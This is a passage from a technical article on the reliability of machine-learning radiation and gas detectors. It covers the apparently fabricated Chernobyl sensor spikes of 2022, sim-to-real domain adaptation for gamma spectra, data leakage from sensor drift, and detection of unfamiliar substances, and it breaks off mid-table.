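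Santamarta counts slightly more affected detectors, 42, finds that their 63 spikes occurred at only 13 distinct times, and concludes that the data were "plausibly fabricated". According to Zero Day, groups of seven, nine or eleven detectors often spiked together, some of them tens of miles apart, while closer ones stayed at their normal level. Detectors that report on a schedule will share some timestamps anyway, so the locations are stronger evidence than the timing. They count heavily against a real rise in radiation but are weaker evidence of deliberate fabrication, since a fault in the central computer could also affect unrelated detectors at the same moment.

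The computer's records might have shown what happened, but Ukrainian officials told Zetter that Russian soldiers had taken hard drives from the laboratory. Zetter considers possible Russian and Ukrainian motives but labels this discussion speculation. The cause remains unknown, as does who was responsible, if anyone.

### What a model would have made of the data

The Chernobyl network consisted of detectors, a radio link, a database and a map. People, not an AI system, drew conclusions from the data. An AI model fed by such a network would receive the same readings without the doubts that the French specialists raised about them.

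A program that estimates a source term from detector readings searches for the release that best explains them. If detectors on opposite sides of the plant gave false high readings, the program would still return a best estimate, and a forecast of spread based on it could send responders to the wrong place. An adaptive background model could also absorb false readings too small to raise an alarm, just as it can absorb weak sources.

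False readings can also do harm years later, as training data. Labelling the February 2022 Chernobyl archive with the official explanation of the time would teach a classifier that passing vehicles can multiply the dose rate by several hundred. The classifier might then misclassify a real release on a day with heavy traffic as an effect of the vehicles. The Chernobyl spikes differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to mislead a particular model, because they were large enough to mislead people directly.

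Networks can also fail when sensors stop sending data. In June 2017 a wave of cyberattacks on Ukrainian institutions forced staff at Chernobyl to do some radiation checks by hand. A representative told Reuters, in a report carried by Ynetnews, that this affected only the checks on people entering and leaving the zone, although the first official statement had implied that it applied to the whole industrial site. A 2021 attack on Spain's national radiation alert network caused a more extensive failure, in which more than 300 of about 800 sensors lost contact with the control centre. Spain's National Police announced in July 2022 that they had arrested two people over the attack.

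After the Chernobyl spikes, the IAEA received no automatic data from the zone for more than 100 days. The IAEA's *Update 80* (2022) reports that the data returned on 6 June. When a detector stops reporting, a model has to treat the radiation level there as unknown. If it fills the gap with the last reading or the usual average, the map will show normal radiation where nobody is measuring it.

### Authenticated transmission

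A network can protect its readings in transit by attaching a short code to each one. The detector and the receiving station share a secret key, and the detector calculates

t = MAC(key, detector number, time, reading)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The station repeats the calculation on the message it receives. If the reading, the time or the detector number has changed on the way, the two codes will almost certainly differ, and the station can reject the message. Including the time also lets the station recognise an old message that arrives again.

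A valid code proves where a reading came from, but the reading can still be wrong, because a detector with disturbed electronics will attach a valid code to a false value. A network that verifies readings only on arrival also cannot detect later changes to them. If the network kept the code with each reading and used a digital signature that outsiders can verify without the secret key, a regulator or a forecasting program could repeat the check before using the data.

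### Independent sensors and neighbouring stations

A fault in one base station can affect all 66 detectors that depend on it, so their readings are not independent. Wood and colleagues recommend combining wired and wireless detectors. The Chernobyl zone had 28 cabled detectors from an older network as a backup, but the researchers could not find out how many still worked. Some stations also had air filters, which collect radioactive particles and are far more sensitive than the dose-rate detectors. Staff normally took the filters to a laboratory every week, but they apparently could not do so during the occupation.

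Measurements in other countries are a further check if the suspected hazard could have travelled that far. Neither Poland nor the European countries in contact with IRSN recorded an increase in February 2022. This is evidence against a large release, but hardly evidence against local dust, which would not have reached them. In 2017, several European countries did detect ruthenium-106 in the air. Reversemode's *Addressing the Exploitation of Radiation Fear* (2025) describes how scientists used those measurements to trace the release to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which denied responsibility.

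Software can compare readings from neighbouring stations. Normal dose rates differ widely across the Chernobyl zone, so the software should first divide each reading by that station's baseline. If five neighbouring stations have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 576, the average is 116, which suggests a regional emergency, but the median is only 1.0. Comparing each ratio with the median shows that the fifth station is the outlier.

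Checking a station against its neighbours only works while most of the neighbours are giving accurate readings. Wood and colleagues found that 15 detectors were operating during the day on 25 February, and all of them peaked between 09:20 and 10:50. A program that compared each station's highest reading that morning would have found general agreement, and the stations that might have given different readings had already stopped reporting.

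Agreement between sensors does not prove that there is a hazard either. In December 2024, social media users claimed that an Israeli strike on a Syrian weapons depot had been nuclear, citing a rise in radiation recorded across Cyprus. The readings were genuine and came from an official network. Santamarta compared them with a week of rainfall data and found that the short spikes followed the rain, which had brought natural radioactivity to the ground. This pattern was not visible in data from the day of the strike alone.

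### Plausibility limits and local records

A plausibility check compares a reading with what physics allows. The calculation by Wood and colleagues can serve as one. If the proposed cause is disturbed soil, any ratio above three needs another explanation. Wind speed limits how soon a cloud can reach the next station. Once material has settled, the rate of decay limits how quickly the dose rate can fall, unless something washes the material away or covers it. Even radon decay products take at least an hour and a half to lose 90 per cent of their activity.

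Such limits must depend on the suspected cause, because a real accident can also produce extreme values. An upper limit on the dose rate alone would have rejected the Chernobyl spikes, but it could also reject the first readings from a damaged reactor. Safer software would keep the reading, mark it as doubtful and request a second measurement, ideally from a different type of instrument.

The detector's own records can help to distinguish between the remaining explanations. The Chernobyl detectors stored their measurements in memory as well as transmitting them. The table shows what investigators would find in three kinds of evidence under each explanation, assuming that the network had used authentication codes and checked them at every stage.

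| Explanation | Authentication code | Detector's memory | Air filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated dust or a leak of particles | Valid | Spike | Extra radioactivity |
| Disturbed detector electronics | Valid | Spike | Normal |
| Disrupted radio reception | Invalid | No spike | Normal |
| Data changed after leaving the detector | Invalid | No spike | Normal |

Wood and colleagues proposed retrieving the stored data once the zone was accessible again and comparing them with the records of the cabled backup detectors. This comparison would show whether the detectors had measured a rise, but it would not distinguish disrupted reception from fabrication, because both leave the same evidence in the last two rows. Investigators would also need the records of the base station and the central computer, and a copy kept elsewhere would have survived the loss of the hard drives.

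Each detector also holds only 12,800 records before it overwrites the oldest, so at one record an hour its memory covers about 17 months. Santamarta knows of no attempt to retrieve the February 2022 data and thinks it is now too late. Reaching the detectors in time would have been dangerous because the retreating troops had left landmines across the zone.

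## Training data that does not match the field

A model can misidentify a hazard because its training examples differed from the readings it receives in the field, even when the detector works properly and those readings arrive unaltered. Preventing this would take measurements of every substance at many distances, behind many materials and against many backgrounds. Few organisations can afford that, so developers often train on simulated data instead.

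### Why developers simulate

Besides the cost, real spectra are hard to label. Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024), in *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, point out that researchers know which source they placed in front of the detector but cannot tell which photons came from it, because the spectrum also contains photons from natural radioactivity and cosmic rays. Neural networks may also need many examples. The paper cites an estimate from research on photographs that 99 per cent accuracy requires 38 million images per category, whereas its own collection of real measurements contains about 25,500 spectra.

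Spectra can be simulated without radioactive material. The team used GADRAS, a program that calculates how a detector responds to a source, to produce 1.4 million spectra in less than 15 minutes on a laptop. They varied the distance, the detector's height, the shielding and the energy calibration, and matched the simulated natural background to real measurements.

At least one manufacturer, Mirion Technologies, works in a similar way. In its poster *3NID*, Samie describes building both the training and the test data for an identifier from up to 480 simulations. A test set built this way shares the training set's errors, so it cannot measure the simulation-to-field gap, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained on simulated data and then applied to real measurements. Fjeldsted, Morrow and colleagues observe in *A novel methodology for gamma-ray spectra dataset procurement* that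 researchers have tried many algorithms on gamma-ray spectra but paid little attention to how they assemble the training data.

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Lalor and colleagues divide distribution shift into three types. Let x be a spectrum and y its correct label, and let P_train and P_field be the probabilities in the training data and in use. Covariate shift means that the mix of spectra changes while each spectrum still points to the same answer:

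P_train(x) ≠ P_field(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_field(y | x)

Training data does not match the field if most of the radioactive sources used in training were bare and most of those at a border crossing are behind steel. A spectrum of shielded caesium still indicates caesium, but the model was trained on few such spectra.

Prior shift means that the labels occur in different proportions, while each isotope produces the same range of spectra as before:

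P_train(y) ≠ P_field(y), while P_train(x | y) = P_field(x | y)

Iodine-131, which hospitals give to thyroid patients, has its main peak at 364 keV. Barium-133, which laboratories use to calibrate instruments, has its main peak at 356 keV, too close for a sodium iodide detector to separate. If the training data contain equal numbers of spectra from each, the model learns to give each a probability of 50 per cent when a weak spectrum fits both equally well, which is correct for the training data. At a border crossing where iodine turns up 50 times as often as barium, the correct probability of iodine for the same spectrum is 50/51, or 98 per cent.

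Concept shift means that the same isotope produces different spectra:

P_train(x | y) ≠ P_field(x | y)

Gain drift can make field data differ from the training data, for example by moving the caesium peak to 695 keV. A different detector or an unfamiliar background can have a similar effect.

The definitions overlap. If more of the caesium in the field is shielded, the range of caesium spectra changes, so the shielding example also fits the formula for concept shift. Whether a given spectrum still indicates the same source matters more to a user than which definition applies. More shielding doesn't change what a spectrum indicates, and extra training examples can help. After gain drift, however, a peak at 695 keV can indicate caesium, which it never did in the training data.

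In an earlier study of the effect of such mismatches, *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification*, Fjeldsted, Morrow and colleagues (2024) trained four classifiers on one dataset and tested them on twelve others with different distances, shielding and backgrounds. They developed a statistical measure of the similarity between training and test spectra and related it to the classifiers' performance. A method based on many small decision trees significantly outperformed the other three, including a neural network, at identifying barium-133, cobalt-60, caesium-137 and europium-152. A ranking based on twelve test sets is more informative than one based on a single set, where a classifier may do well only because it happens to suit those conditions.

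### From simulated to real spectra

Lalor and colleagues then tried to reduce the loss. They trained several neural networks on 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and tested them on real spectra of the same isotopes. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had recorded the real spectra in 2018, 15,091 with handheld lanthanum bromide detectors and 10,440 with handheld sodium iodide detectors. Each spectrum contained one source, either bare or behind steel, lead or polyethylene.

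One of the networks was a transformer, which divides the spectrum into segments and learns which segments to use together, even if far apart. Trained only on simulated spectra, it correctly identified 75.4 per cent of the lanthanum bromide test spectra.

The transformer identified only 17 per cent of the potassium-40 spectra correctly. A lanthanum bromide crystal is slightly radioactive and adds its own X-ray peak at 32 keV. By masking parts of a potassium spectrum, the researchers found that the transformer relied on this peak and not on potassium's own peak at 1,460 keV. It misidentified the crystal's X-rays as those of europium-152, at 40 keV. Because potassium is present almost everywhere, this error would produce false reports of europium.

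### Aligning the two sets of data

The researchers had real spectra from the same detectors, but withheld the labels from the networks to imitate an agency that has many spectra but doesn't know what they contain. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled data like this to adjust a model to new conditions. The most consistent of the seven methods they compared reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of data.

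The network first converts each spectrum into a list of numbers called a feature vector, on which its last layer bases the answer. A function called a kernel then scores the similarity of any two feature vectors a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The program averages this score over pairs of simulated spectra (S), over pairs of real spectra (R), and over pairs with one of each (C). It combines the averages as

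MMD² = S + R − 2C

If the two sets have the same distribution, a simulated spectrum is on average as similar to a real one as to another simulated one, and MMD² is close to zero. In an invented example, each feature vector is a single number and σ is 1. Two simulated spectra have features 0 and 1, and two real ones have features 2 and 3. S and R are both 0.80 (counting each spectrum's similarity to itself) and C is 0.22, so MMD² is 1.16. If the network changes so that the real spectra have features 0.5 and 1.5, C rises to 0.74 and MMD² falls to 0.12.

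During training the network minimises

L + λ × MMD²

where L measures its errors on the labelled simulated spectra and λ sets the weight of the alignment. Without L, the network could bring the discrepancy to zero by giving every spectrum the same features, which would make identification impossible.

After alignment, the transformer's accuracy on the lanthanum bromide spectra rose from 0.754 to 0.904, and it identified 83 per cent of the potassium spectra, now using the peak at 1,460 keV. The table compares the transformer with two older designs: a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which channels are neighbours, and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns such as peaks.

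| Detector and network | Simulated data only | After MMD alignment | Trained on labelled real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum bromide, transformer | 0.754 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Lanthanum bromide, fully connected | 0.743 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Lanthanum bromide, convolutional | 0.800 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Sodium iodide, transformer | 0.749 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| Sodium iodide, fully connected | 0.748 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
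| Sodium iodide, convolutional | 0.818 | 0.833 | 1.000 |

The convolutional network gained little from maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It did better with a method that matches only the spread of the features and the correlations between them, reaching 0.937 on lanthanum bromide and 0.895 on sodium iodide. Some other combinations of method and network lowered accuracy slightly, so an agency could not assume that any given method would help.

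Alignment also improved the transformer's confidence calibration. On lanthanum bromide, its expected calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.044. If the error before alignment was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97 per cent, while only 75 per cent of its answers were right.

An agency might gain less than the researchers, who tried 100 settings for each combination of method and network and kept the labels on a separate set of real spectra for validation. If they used those labels to choose the settings, an agency without labels could not repeat the procedure exactly.

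The unlabelled data were also unusually convenient because every spectrum contained one of the 32 isotopes. A border crossing's archive consists almost entirely of spectra of background and natural radioactivity. Forcing the features of these spectra to resemble those of a simulated set full of caesium and cobalt could make the model mistake ordinary background for those isotopes and cause false alarms, but the experiment did not test this.

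An agency can check for a mismatch without any labels by training a second classifier to distinguish simulated spectra from real ones. If this classifier does no better than chance, it has found no difference between them. Given one spectrum of each kind, the researchers' version would pick out the real one about 86 per cent of the time for lanthanum bromide detectors and 79 per cent for sodium iodide detectors. The classifier does not show which differences affect the identification.

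### Why alignment helped less between two simulators

The researchers also trained networks on GADRAS spectra and tested them on spectra from Geant4, which simulates the paths of individual particles. This test used 55 isotopes in mixtures, and the networks had to estimate each isotope's share. The score was

1 − ½ Σ |estimated share − true share|

If a sample is half caesium and half cobalt and the network estimates 70 and 30 per cent, the score is 1 − ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8.

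The transformer scored 0.653 without alignment. With MMD it scored 0.667 according to the paper's table and 0.689 according to its text. The best of the other methods raised its score to 0.691, while training on labelled Geant4 spectra raised it to 0.895. None of the seven methods improved the convolutional network.

Lalor and colleagues attribute the small gain to concept shift. They had mixed the spectra and added noise in the same way for both simulators, so the isotopes occurred in similar proportions and the signals had similar strengths. The simulators still differed mainly in the spectrum they produced for each isotope. MMD compares the two sets as a whole, regardless of isotope, so it can make them overlap while the features of caesium in one still differ from those of caesium in the other. A plot of the features supports this explanation, because the two sets overlapped much better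 after alignment even though the score had hardly risen.

However, another of their measurements fits the explanation less well. For each isotope, they divided the average distance between spectra from different sets by the average distance between spectra from the same set. The ratio was about 1.4 for the two simulators but 1.9 for simulated and real spectra, even though alignment worked much better for the latter. Differences in shielding also raise this ratio, so it does not measure concept shift alone. The tasks differed too, and estimating the shares in a mixture is harder than naming a single strong source, which could explain part of the contrast. A test that used the same task for both comparisons would separate these explanations.

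### What the perfect score measures

Networks trained on labelled real spectra made no mistakes on the test set. In the 2024 paper, which used the same measurements, Lalor and colleagues call the data relatively simple and report that about 500 training spectra are enough for a perfect score. Each spectrum has only one source and a strong signal. With 32 isotopes and four shielding options, there are at most 128 combinations, or about 118 lanthanum bromide spectra for each. Unless the researchers kept whole combinations out of the training data, almost every test spectrum closely resembled some of the training spectra.

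The perfect score therefore shows that the networks could recognise these sources in this setting. It provides little evidence of how they would perform on weak sources recorded from a moving vehicle, as in the RADAI simulations. The accuracy of 0.904 after alignment comes from the same easy test and could also be lower elsewhere. The easiness of the test makes the simulation-only result look worse, because the transformer failed on a quarter of these clear, single-source measurements. The laboratory has withheld the real spectra as sensitive, so outsiders cannot examine them.

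A few labelled spectra helped more than thousands of unlabelled ones. In the 2024 study, a similar transformer trained on simulated data scored 0.745 on lanthanum bromide. Further training on 64 labelled real spectra, an average of two per isotope, raised the score to 0.955. A network trained on those 64 spectra alone scored 0.795, so the simulated data still helped considerably.

The pretraining also led the network to base its answers on better evidence. Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, a common medical isotope, and the spectra of both have a peak at 140.5 keV. The network trained on only 64 real spectra relied on this peak and often confused the two. The pretrained network also used the 739.5 keV peak, which only molybdenum-99 produces.

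With 1,024 labelled spectra, both approaches scored 1.000, so pretraining no longer helped. On harder tasks, it can still help with more labelled data. Lalor (2025), in *Enhancing radioisotope identification in gamma spectra with transfer learning*, found the greatest benefit with about 100 to 100,000 labelled spectra from the new setting. An agency with access to a few licensed sources may gain more from a day of labelled measurements than from a more elaborate alignment method.

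### Identifying a gas before its release

Real measurements can also be misleading training data. In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published recordings of ten gases, including ammonia, benzene and carbon monoxide, made with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. They tested each gas at six distances, three wind speeds and five heater voltages, and repeated every combination 20 times, which produced 18,000 recordings. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, so the full set took 54 days of measurement, spread over 16 months. Other researchers adopted the dataset as a standard test for gas classifiers.

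Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset*, reconstructed the order of the recordings from the times in the file names. The published description could suggest a random order, but the dataset's creators had recorded the gases in separate batches, sometimes weeks or months apart. The sensors had drifted in the meantime, so their signal in clean air showed roughly when a recording was made, and therefore which gas would follow.

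In every recording, the gas entered only after 20 seconds. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second. It identified the gas correctly in 94.3 per cent of the test recordings, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. By 40 seconds, when the gas had reached the sensors, accuracy was 100 per cent. Someone who saw only the later result would have concluded that the sensors could identify the gases perfectly.

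This is an example of data leakage, in which the training and test data share information that helps predict the answer but will be missing in real use. The researchers had split the recordings at random, using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, as is common in machine learning. A random split puts recordings made minutes apart in both sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising the date.

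The usual correction for a drifting baseline is to subtract each sensor's starting value. This reduced accuracy at the start of a recording to the level of guessing, but five seconds later, still without any gas, accuracy was clearly better than guessing. The sensors also drift within a recording, and that drift differed between batches too.

Dennler and colleagues then looked for the part of the data least affected by drift. They chose methanol, ethylene and butanol, which they had recorded close together in time, and used a more stable group of sensors, leaving out the one that drifted most. With the starting values subtracted, the classifier's accuracy was little better than guessing (33 per cent) until the gas entered and then rose to just above 60 per cent, as it should in a valid test. This score may be somewhat too low for these sensors in general, because the chosen group stood to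 one side of the main plume and probably received less gas, but it is still far below the 100 per cent accuracy on ten gases.

Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the dataset to test gas classifiers, at least one of which reported 100 per cent accuracy. None described subtracting the baseline or taking any other step to correct for drift. Dennler and colleagues worry that such scores made better experiments look like failures. They also praise Vergara's team for publishing the raw signals with exact times, without which nobody could have found the problem. Jordi Fonollosa, a member of that team, is a co-author of the critique.

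### Later re-evaluations

Chang, Byun and colleagues (2023) confirmed the finding in *A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor*. They applied several deep-learning methods to the data at different times and sensor positions and could also identify the gas before its release.

Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023), in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, re-examined one of the affected studies, in which Imam and Cleland (2020) ran a network modelled on the brain's smell circuits on a low-power Intel chip. Dennler and colleagues reproduced the network's recognition of toluene, then obtained equally good recognition using data from five seconds before the toluene entered the tunnel.

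It also found a more direct form of leakage. In most of the original tests, the network had to recognise a recording it had already learned, with 60 per cent of the values replaced by noise and the rest unchanged. The network failed on separate recordings of the same gases. Eight lines of code that stored the training recordings and looked for the best match did at least as well on the original task. The network can restore a damaged recording, but the original tests had not shown that it could recognise a gas.

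*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) still uses this dataset. It splits the data at random and reports an accuracy of 1.0000 on known gases. It also reports flagging 99.57 per cent of samples of gases absent from training, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Those gases were usually also recorded on dates absent from training, so drift may have contributed to both results. Chen and colleagues scaled each sensor's signal before training, which may have removed some of the difference between batches, but the 2022 analysis showed that subtracting the starting value was not enough. They present similar scores at five distances from the gas source as evidence of robustness, but they trained a new model at each distance, so the scores do not show whether a model trained at one distance would work at another.

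### Recording order and splitting by time

In an invented example of this kind of data leakage, a laboratory records chlorine in January, when a sensor's resistance in clean air is 40 kilohms, and ammonia in March, when it has drifted to 50 kilohms. A classifier can score perfectly on a random split of these recordings by labelling every recording with an initial resistance above 45 kilohms as ammonia. In April, with the resistance at 55 kilohms, it would report every chlorine leak as ammonia.

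If the laboratory presents the gases in random order, each gas is measured at initial resistances of both 40 and 50 kilohms. The initial resistance then doesn't indicate which gas is present, and the classifier has to learn from the sensor's response. Dennler and colleagues recommend randomising the other conditions as well, such as wind speed, and measuring a reference gas at short intervals to track the drift.

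Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026), in *Online gas classification at the edge*, presented carbon monoxide, methane and ethylene in random order. At the moment the gas changed, their classifier was right 38.5 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Over the full 20 seconds of each exposure, it averaged 88 per cent. When they added mixtures of two gases, the average fell to 65 per cent. Their simple carbon monoxide alarm, which ran on a low-power chip, was right 74.6 per cent of the time, but a device that never raised an alarm would have scored about 67 per cent, because carbon monoxide made up only a third of the test exposures.

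Testing gases in random order does not show how a classifier will perform months later. The 900 exposures for each of the main tests took only about five hours in total, too short for the sensors to age much. To test the effect of ageing, researchers need to train on early recordings and test on later ones, with all the gases included in each period. In the invented example, holding back the March recordings for testing would remove ammonia from the training data. Dennler and colleagues therefore advise laboratories that cannot randomise the order to record each gas in several batches at different times, and to keep whole batches together when they split the data.

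UCI's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), which contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, supports such a test. Its stated aim is good performance over time, and researchers usually divide it into ten consecutive batches. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) uses labels from the earliest batches and adapts the model to later ones, much as Lalor and colleagues adapted theirs from simulated to real spectra. Few datasets of this kind exist. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (2025), Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch found that some were outdated or lacked experimental detail, and published a new one covering 12 months.

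A buyer wants to know whether a model trained on the manufacturer's unit will work on the unit they receive. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026) uses recordings from five electronic noses of identical design, whose signals still differ because of variations in the hardware and the day of measurement. Training on some units and testing on another gives a more realistic estimate of performance on a new unit than mixing recordings from all of them.

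*Physics-Guided Concentration Inference from Resistance Transients* (2026) groups related carbon monoxide measurements in the same way, which prevents data leakage. Its main dataset has 192 measurement cycles, but few are independent because they belong to only 24 groups, an average of three groups for each of the eight concentrations.

| How researchers recorded the data | How they split it | What the score measures |
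|---|---|---|
| One gas at a time | At random | Partly the recording date |
| Gases in random order | At random | Recognition under the same conditions |
| All gases in each of several periods | By period | Recognition after the sensors have aged |
| All gases on each of several units | By unit | Recognition on an unfamiliar unit |

Splitting the data differently does not help if the labels come from the inputs. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes this fault in the first release of its own dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks. A rule applied fixed limits to eight columns to produce the labels, and the models received those same columns as inputs. The other 20 inputs were altered copies of four of those columns. A simple decision tree could recover the labels with 99.5 per cent accuracy because it had rediscovered the rule. Removing the eight columns and their copies would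 have left no sensor data, so the revised benchmark uses tasks whose labels do not come from the inputs.

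## Unfamiliar substances and misplaced confidence

Even a model trained on well-matched data will eventually receive an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input absent from its training data, such as a new compound, an unlisted isotope, or a mixture that resembles none of its ingredients. Many classifiers cannot report any of these because they can only choose from a fixed list of answers. Their confidence scores can be as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

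### Why a classifier always names something

*Rapid Machine Learning-Driven Detection of Pesticides and Dyes Using Raman Spectroscopy* (2025) describes an app with a list of ten substances. Given a new spectrum of the dye crystal violet, the app assigned a probability of 75 per cent to crystal violet and 14 per cent to a second dye. Because crystal violet was on the list, the test does not show how the app would respond to a substance that is not listed.

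Neural networks usually produce such probabilities with the softmax function. The network gives each substance i on the list a raw score zᵢ, and softmax converts the scores into

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a network trained only on caesium-137, cobalt-60 and barium-133 receives a spectrum of iodine-131, whose main peak is very close to barium-133's, and all three raw scores are low.

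| Isotope on the list | Raw score | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | −6 | 0.0025 | 1.8% |
| Cobalt-60 | −7 | 0.0009 | 0.7% |
| Barium-133 | −2 | 0.1353 | 97.6% |

The network reports barium with 97.6 per cent confidence because barium fits less badly than the other two. Raw scores of 4, 3 and 8 would give the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

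Some networks score each substance separately, so they can indicate that none is present. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Raman spectroscopy algorithm based on convolutional neural networks and multilayer perceptrons*, built one for three harmless simulants of nerve agents, using a handheld spectrometer. It recognised every combination in their validation data, but those combinations contained only the three simulants. Scoring substances separately does not ensure that a fourth chemical will score low on all three.

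A hazardous ingredient can also be present in too small an amount to affect the result. According to *Modern Methods for Detection of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*, portable Raman and infrared instruments often miss fentanyl when it makes up less than 5 to 10 per cent of a sample, and they failed to detect it in counterfeit tablets containing 1 per cent because ingredients such as paracetamol overwhelmed its signal. An instrument that reports paracetamol in such a tablet correctly identifies one ingredient but misses the more dangerous one. Software that flags unusual spectra may not help, because the tablet's spectrum looks ordinary.

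### Unexpected chemicals and one-class models

The training examples for an "anything else" category cannot cover every other substance. Glavin and Madden (2018) measured the effect of this gap in *Analysis of the Effect of Unexpected Outliers*. They trained classifiers to identify from Raman spectra chlorinated solvents, which laboratories must dispose of separately. Of their 230 samples, 154 contained a chlorinated solvent and 76 did not. They then added to the test sets 48 spectra of other chemicals, such as sugars, salts and acids, none of which was a chlorinated solvent.

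| Method | Error on expected samples | Error with unexpected samples added |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class nearest neighbour | 6.5% | 35.4% |
| Two-class support vector machine | 4.7% | 38.2% |
| One-class nearest neighbour | 10.9% | 11.0% |

Each test set held about 76 of the original samples, so the increases imply that the two-class methods labelled roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the unexpected chemicals as chlorinated solvents.

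A one-class model learns only from examples of the target and rejects whatever is too different. Glavin and Madden's version measures the average distance D₁ from a new spectrum to its nearest neighbours among the targets, then the average distance D₂ from those neighbours to their own nearest neighbours. It rejects the sample if D₁ divided by D₂ exceeds a threshold. For example, if D₁ is 0.06 and D₂ is 0.02, the ratio is 3, so the model rejects the sample at a threshold of 2. Because the model doesn't use the available negative examples, it can be less accurate on expected samples. In tests on such samples, it made errors 26 per cent of the time when recognising chloroform, compared with 12 per cent for the support vector machine.

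Houston, Glavin and Madden (2020), in *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Spectroscopy Data Using Deep Learning and Data Synthesis*, combined a two-class network with an autoencoder. The network classifies a spectrum, and the autoencoder then checks whether it is an outlier. The autoencoder reconstructs spectra like its training examples well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error is a reason to reject the classification. The paper reports that the combination was accurate on ordinary samples and robust to unexpected ones.

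### Can the listed isotopes explain the spectrum?

*A Semi-Supervised Learning Method to Produce Explainable Radioisotope Proportion Estimates* (Van Omen and Morrow, 2024) describes a similar check for gamma spectra, developed at Sandia National Laboratories. A neural network estimates how much of the source signal comes from each of six isotopes. The program reconstructs the spectrum by combining the isotopes' stored signatures in those proportions, as in a template fit. A second model tests whether the reconstruction is close enough to the measured spectrum.

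An invented example with three energy bands shows why this check works. Isotope A produces 80 per cent of its counts in the low band and 20 per cent in the middle band, and isotope B does the reverse. An unfamiliar source produces 20 per cent in each of those bands and 60 per cent in the high band. No mixture of A and B has any counts in the high band, so 60 per cent of the signal remains unexplained. But if the unfamiliar source produced half its counts in the low band and half in the middle band, an equal mixture of A and B would match it exactly, and the check would not detect it.

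During training, the Sandia network minimises

(1 − β) × L_share + β × L_rebuild

where L_share measures the error in the estimated shares and L_rebuild the difference between the reconstructed and original spectra. Van Omen and Morrow trained 105 networks with different values of β and chose 0.85, which gave good reconstructions without making the shares much less accurate. They trained the final network on 900,000 simulated sodium iodide spectra. Its average error in an isotope's share was 0.035 on simulated test spectra and 0.07 on mixtures that they generated from laboratory measurements.

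Weak spectra are noisy, and the second model reconstructs them badly even when every isotope is familiar, so its threshold depends on signal strength. At each strength, Van Omen and Morrow set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of familiar simulated spectra. Reconstruction errors differed slightly on the laboratory-based spectra, so in real use the model may flag more or less than 1 per cent of familiar spectra. *GAMMA_FLOW* (2025), another program for gamma spectra, can instead set its threshold using a collection of known outliers. That threshold may work better for those outliers than for other unfamiliar sources.

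The Sandia researchers tested the second model with caesium-137 and bismuth-207, which were not on the network's list. When the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 50, the model flagged nearly all spectra in which these isotopes supplied more than half of the source signal. In the simulated one-minute measurements, that ratio corresponds to about 6,700 source counts on a background of 18,000, far more than a passing vehicle would usually produce. Natural sources such as potassium-40 and thorium were harder to flag because their spectra resemble those of the listed isotopes. The model flagged all of them only when the ratio was above 80 and they supplied more than 70 per cent of the signal.

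Reconstruction also offers little protection against confusion between substances on the list, because a wrong mixture can still produce a good fit. The network's estimates for barium-133 measurements included substantial amounts of californium-252, because the two have similar spectra.

The method grew out of Van Omen's master's thesis at the University of Michigan. In *Multilabel proportion prediction and out-of-distribution detection on gamma spectra*, Van Omen, Morrow and colleagues extended it to 37 isotopes in the short-lived products of nuclear fission. They trained the network on simulated data and applied it to measurements from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Their check flags both new sources and familiar isotopes in unfamiliar proportions, because the estimates of each isotope's share can be unreliable for a new mixture even when it contains only familiar isotopes.

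### Distance from familiar samples

A program can also measure how far a new sample lies from the training data. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, tested this with an electronic nose that detects diseases in oak seedlings. They had readings for five disease-causing organisms and an uninfected control, and left each organism out of training in turn. All their classifiers identified the familiar classes correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

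Their network reduces each reading to five numbers before choosing an answer. The program measures the distance from these numbers to the average for each class, relative to the usual spread within classes. With only one number, the squared distance would be

d² = ((z − μ) / σ)²

where z is the reading, μ the class average and σ the standard deviation. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, a reading of 18 is four standard deviations away and d² is 16. The full version also allows for correlations between the five numbers. A reading far from even the nearest class is probably unfamiliar.

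Siwek and colleagues compared this distance with other measures of unfamiliarity. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar sample scores as more unusual than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, they used UCI's 36-month gas dataset, withholding one gas at a time and testing on a batch of recordings not used in training.

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Oak diseases | Gases, with sensor drift |
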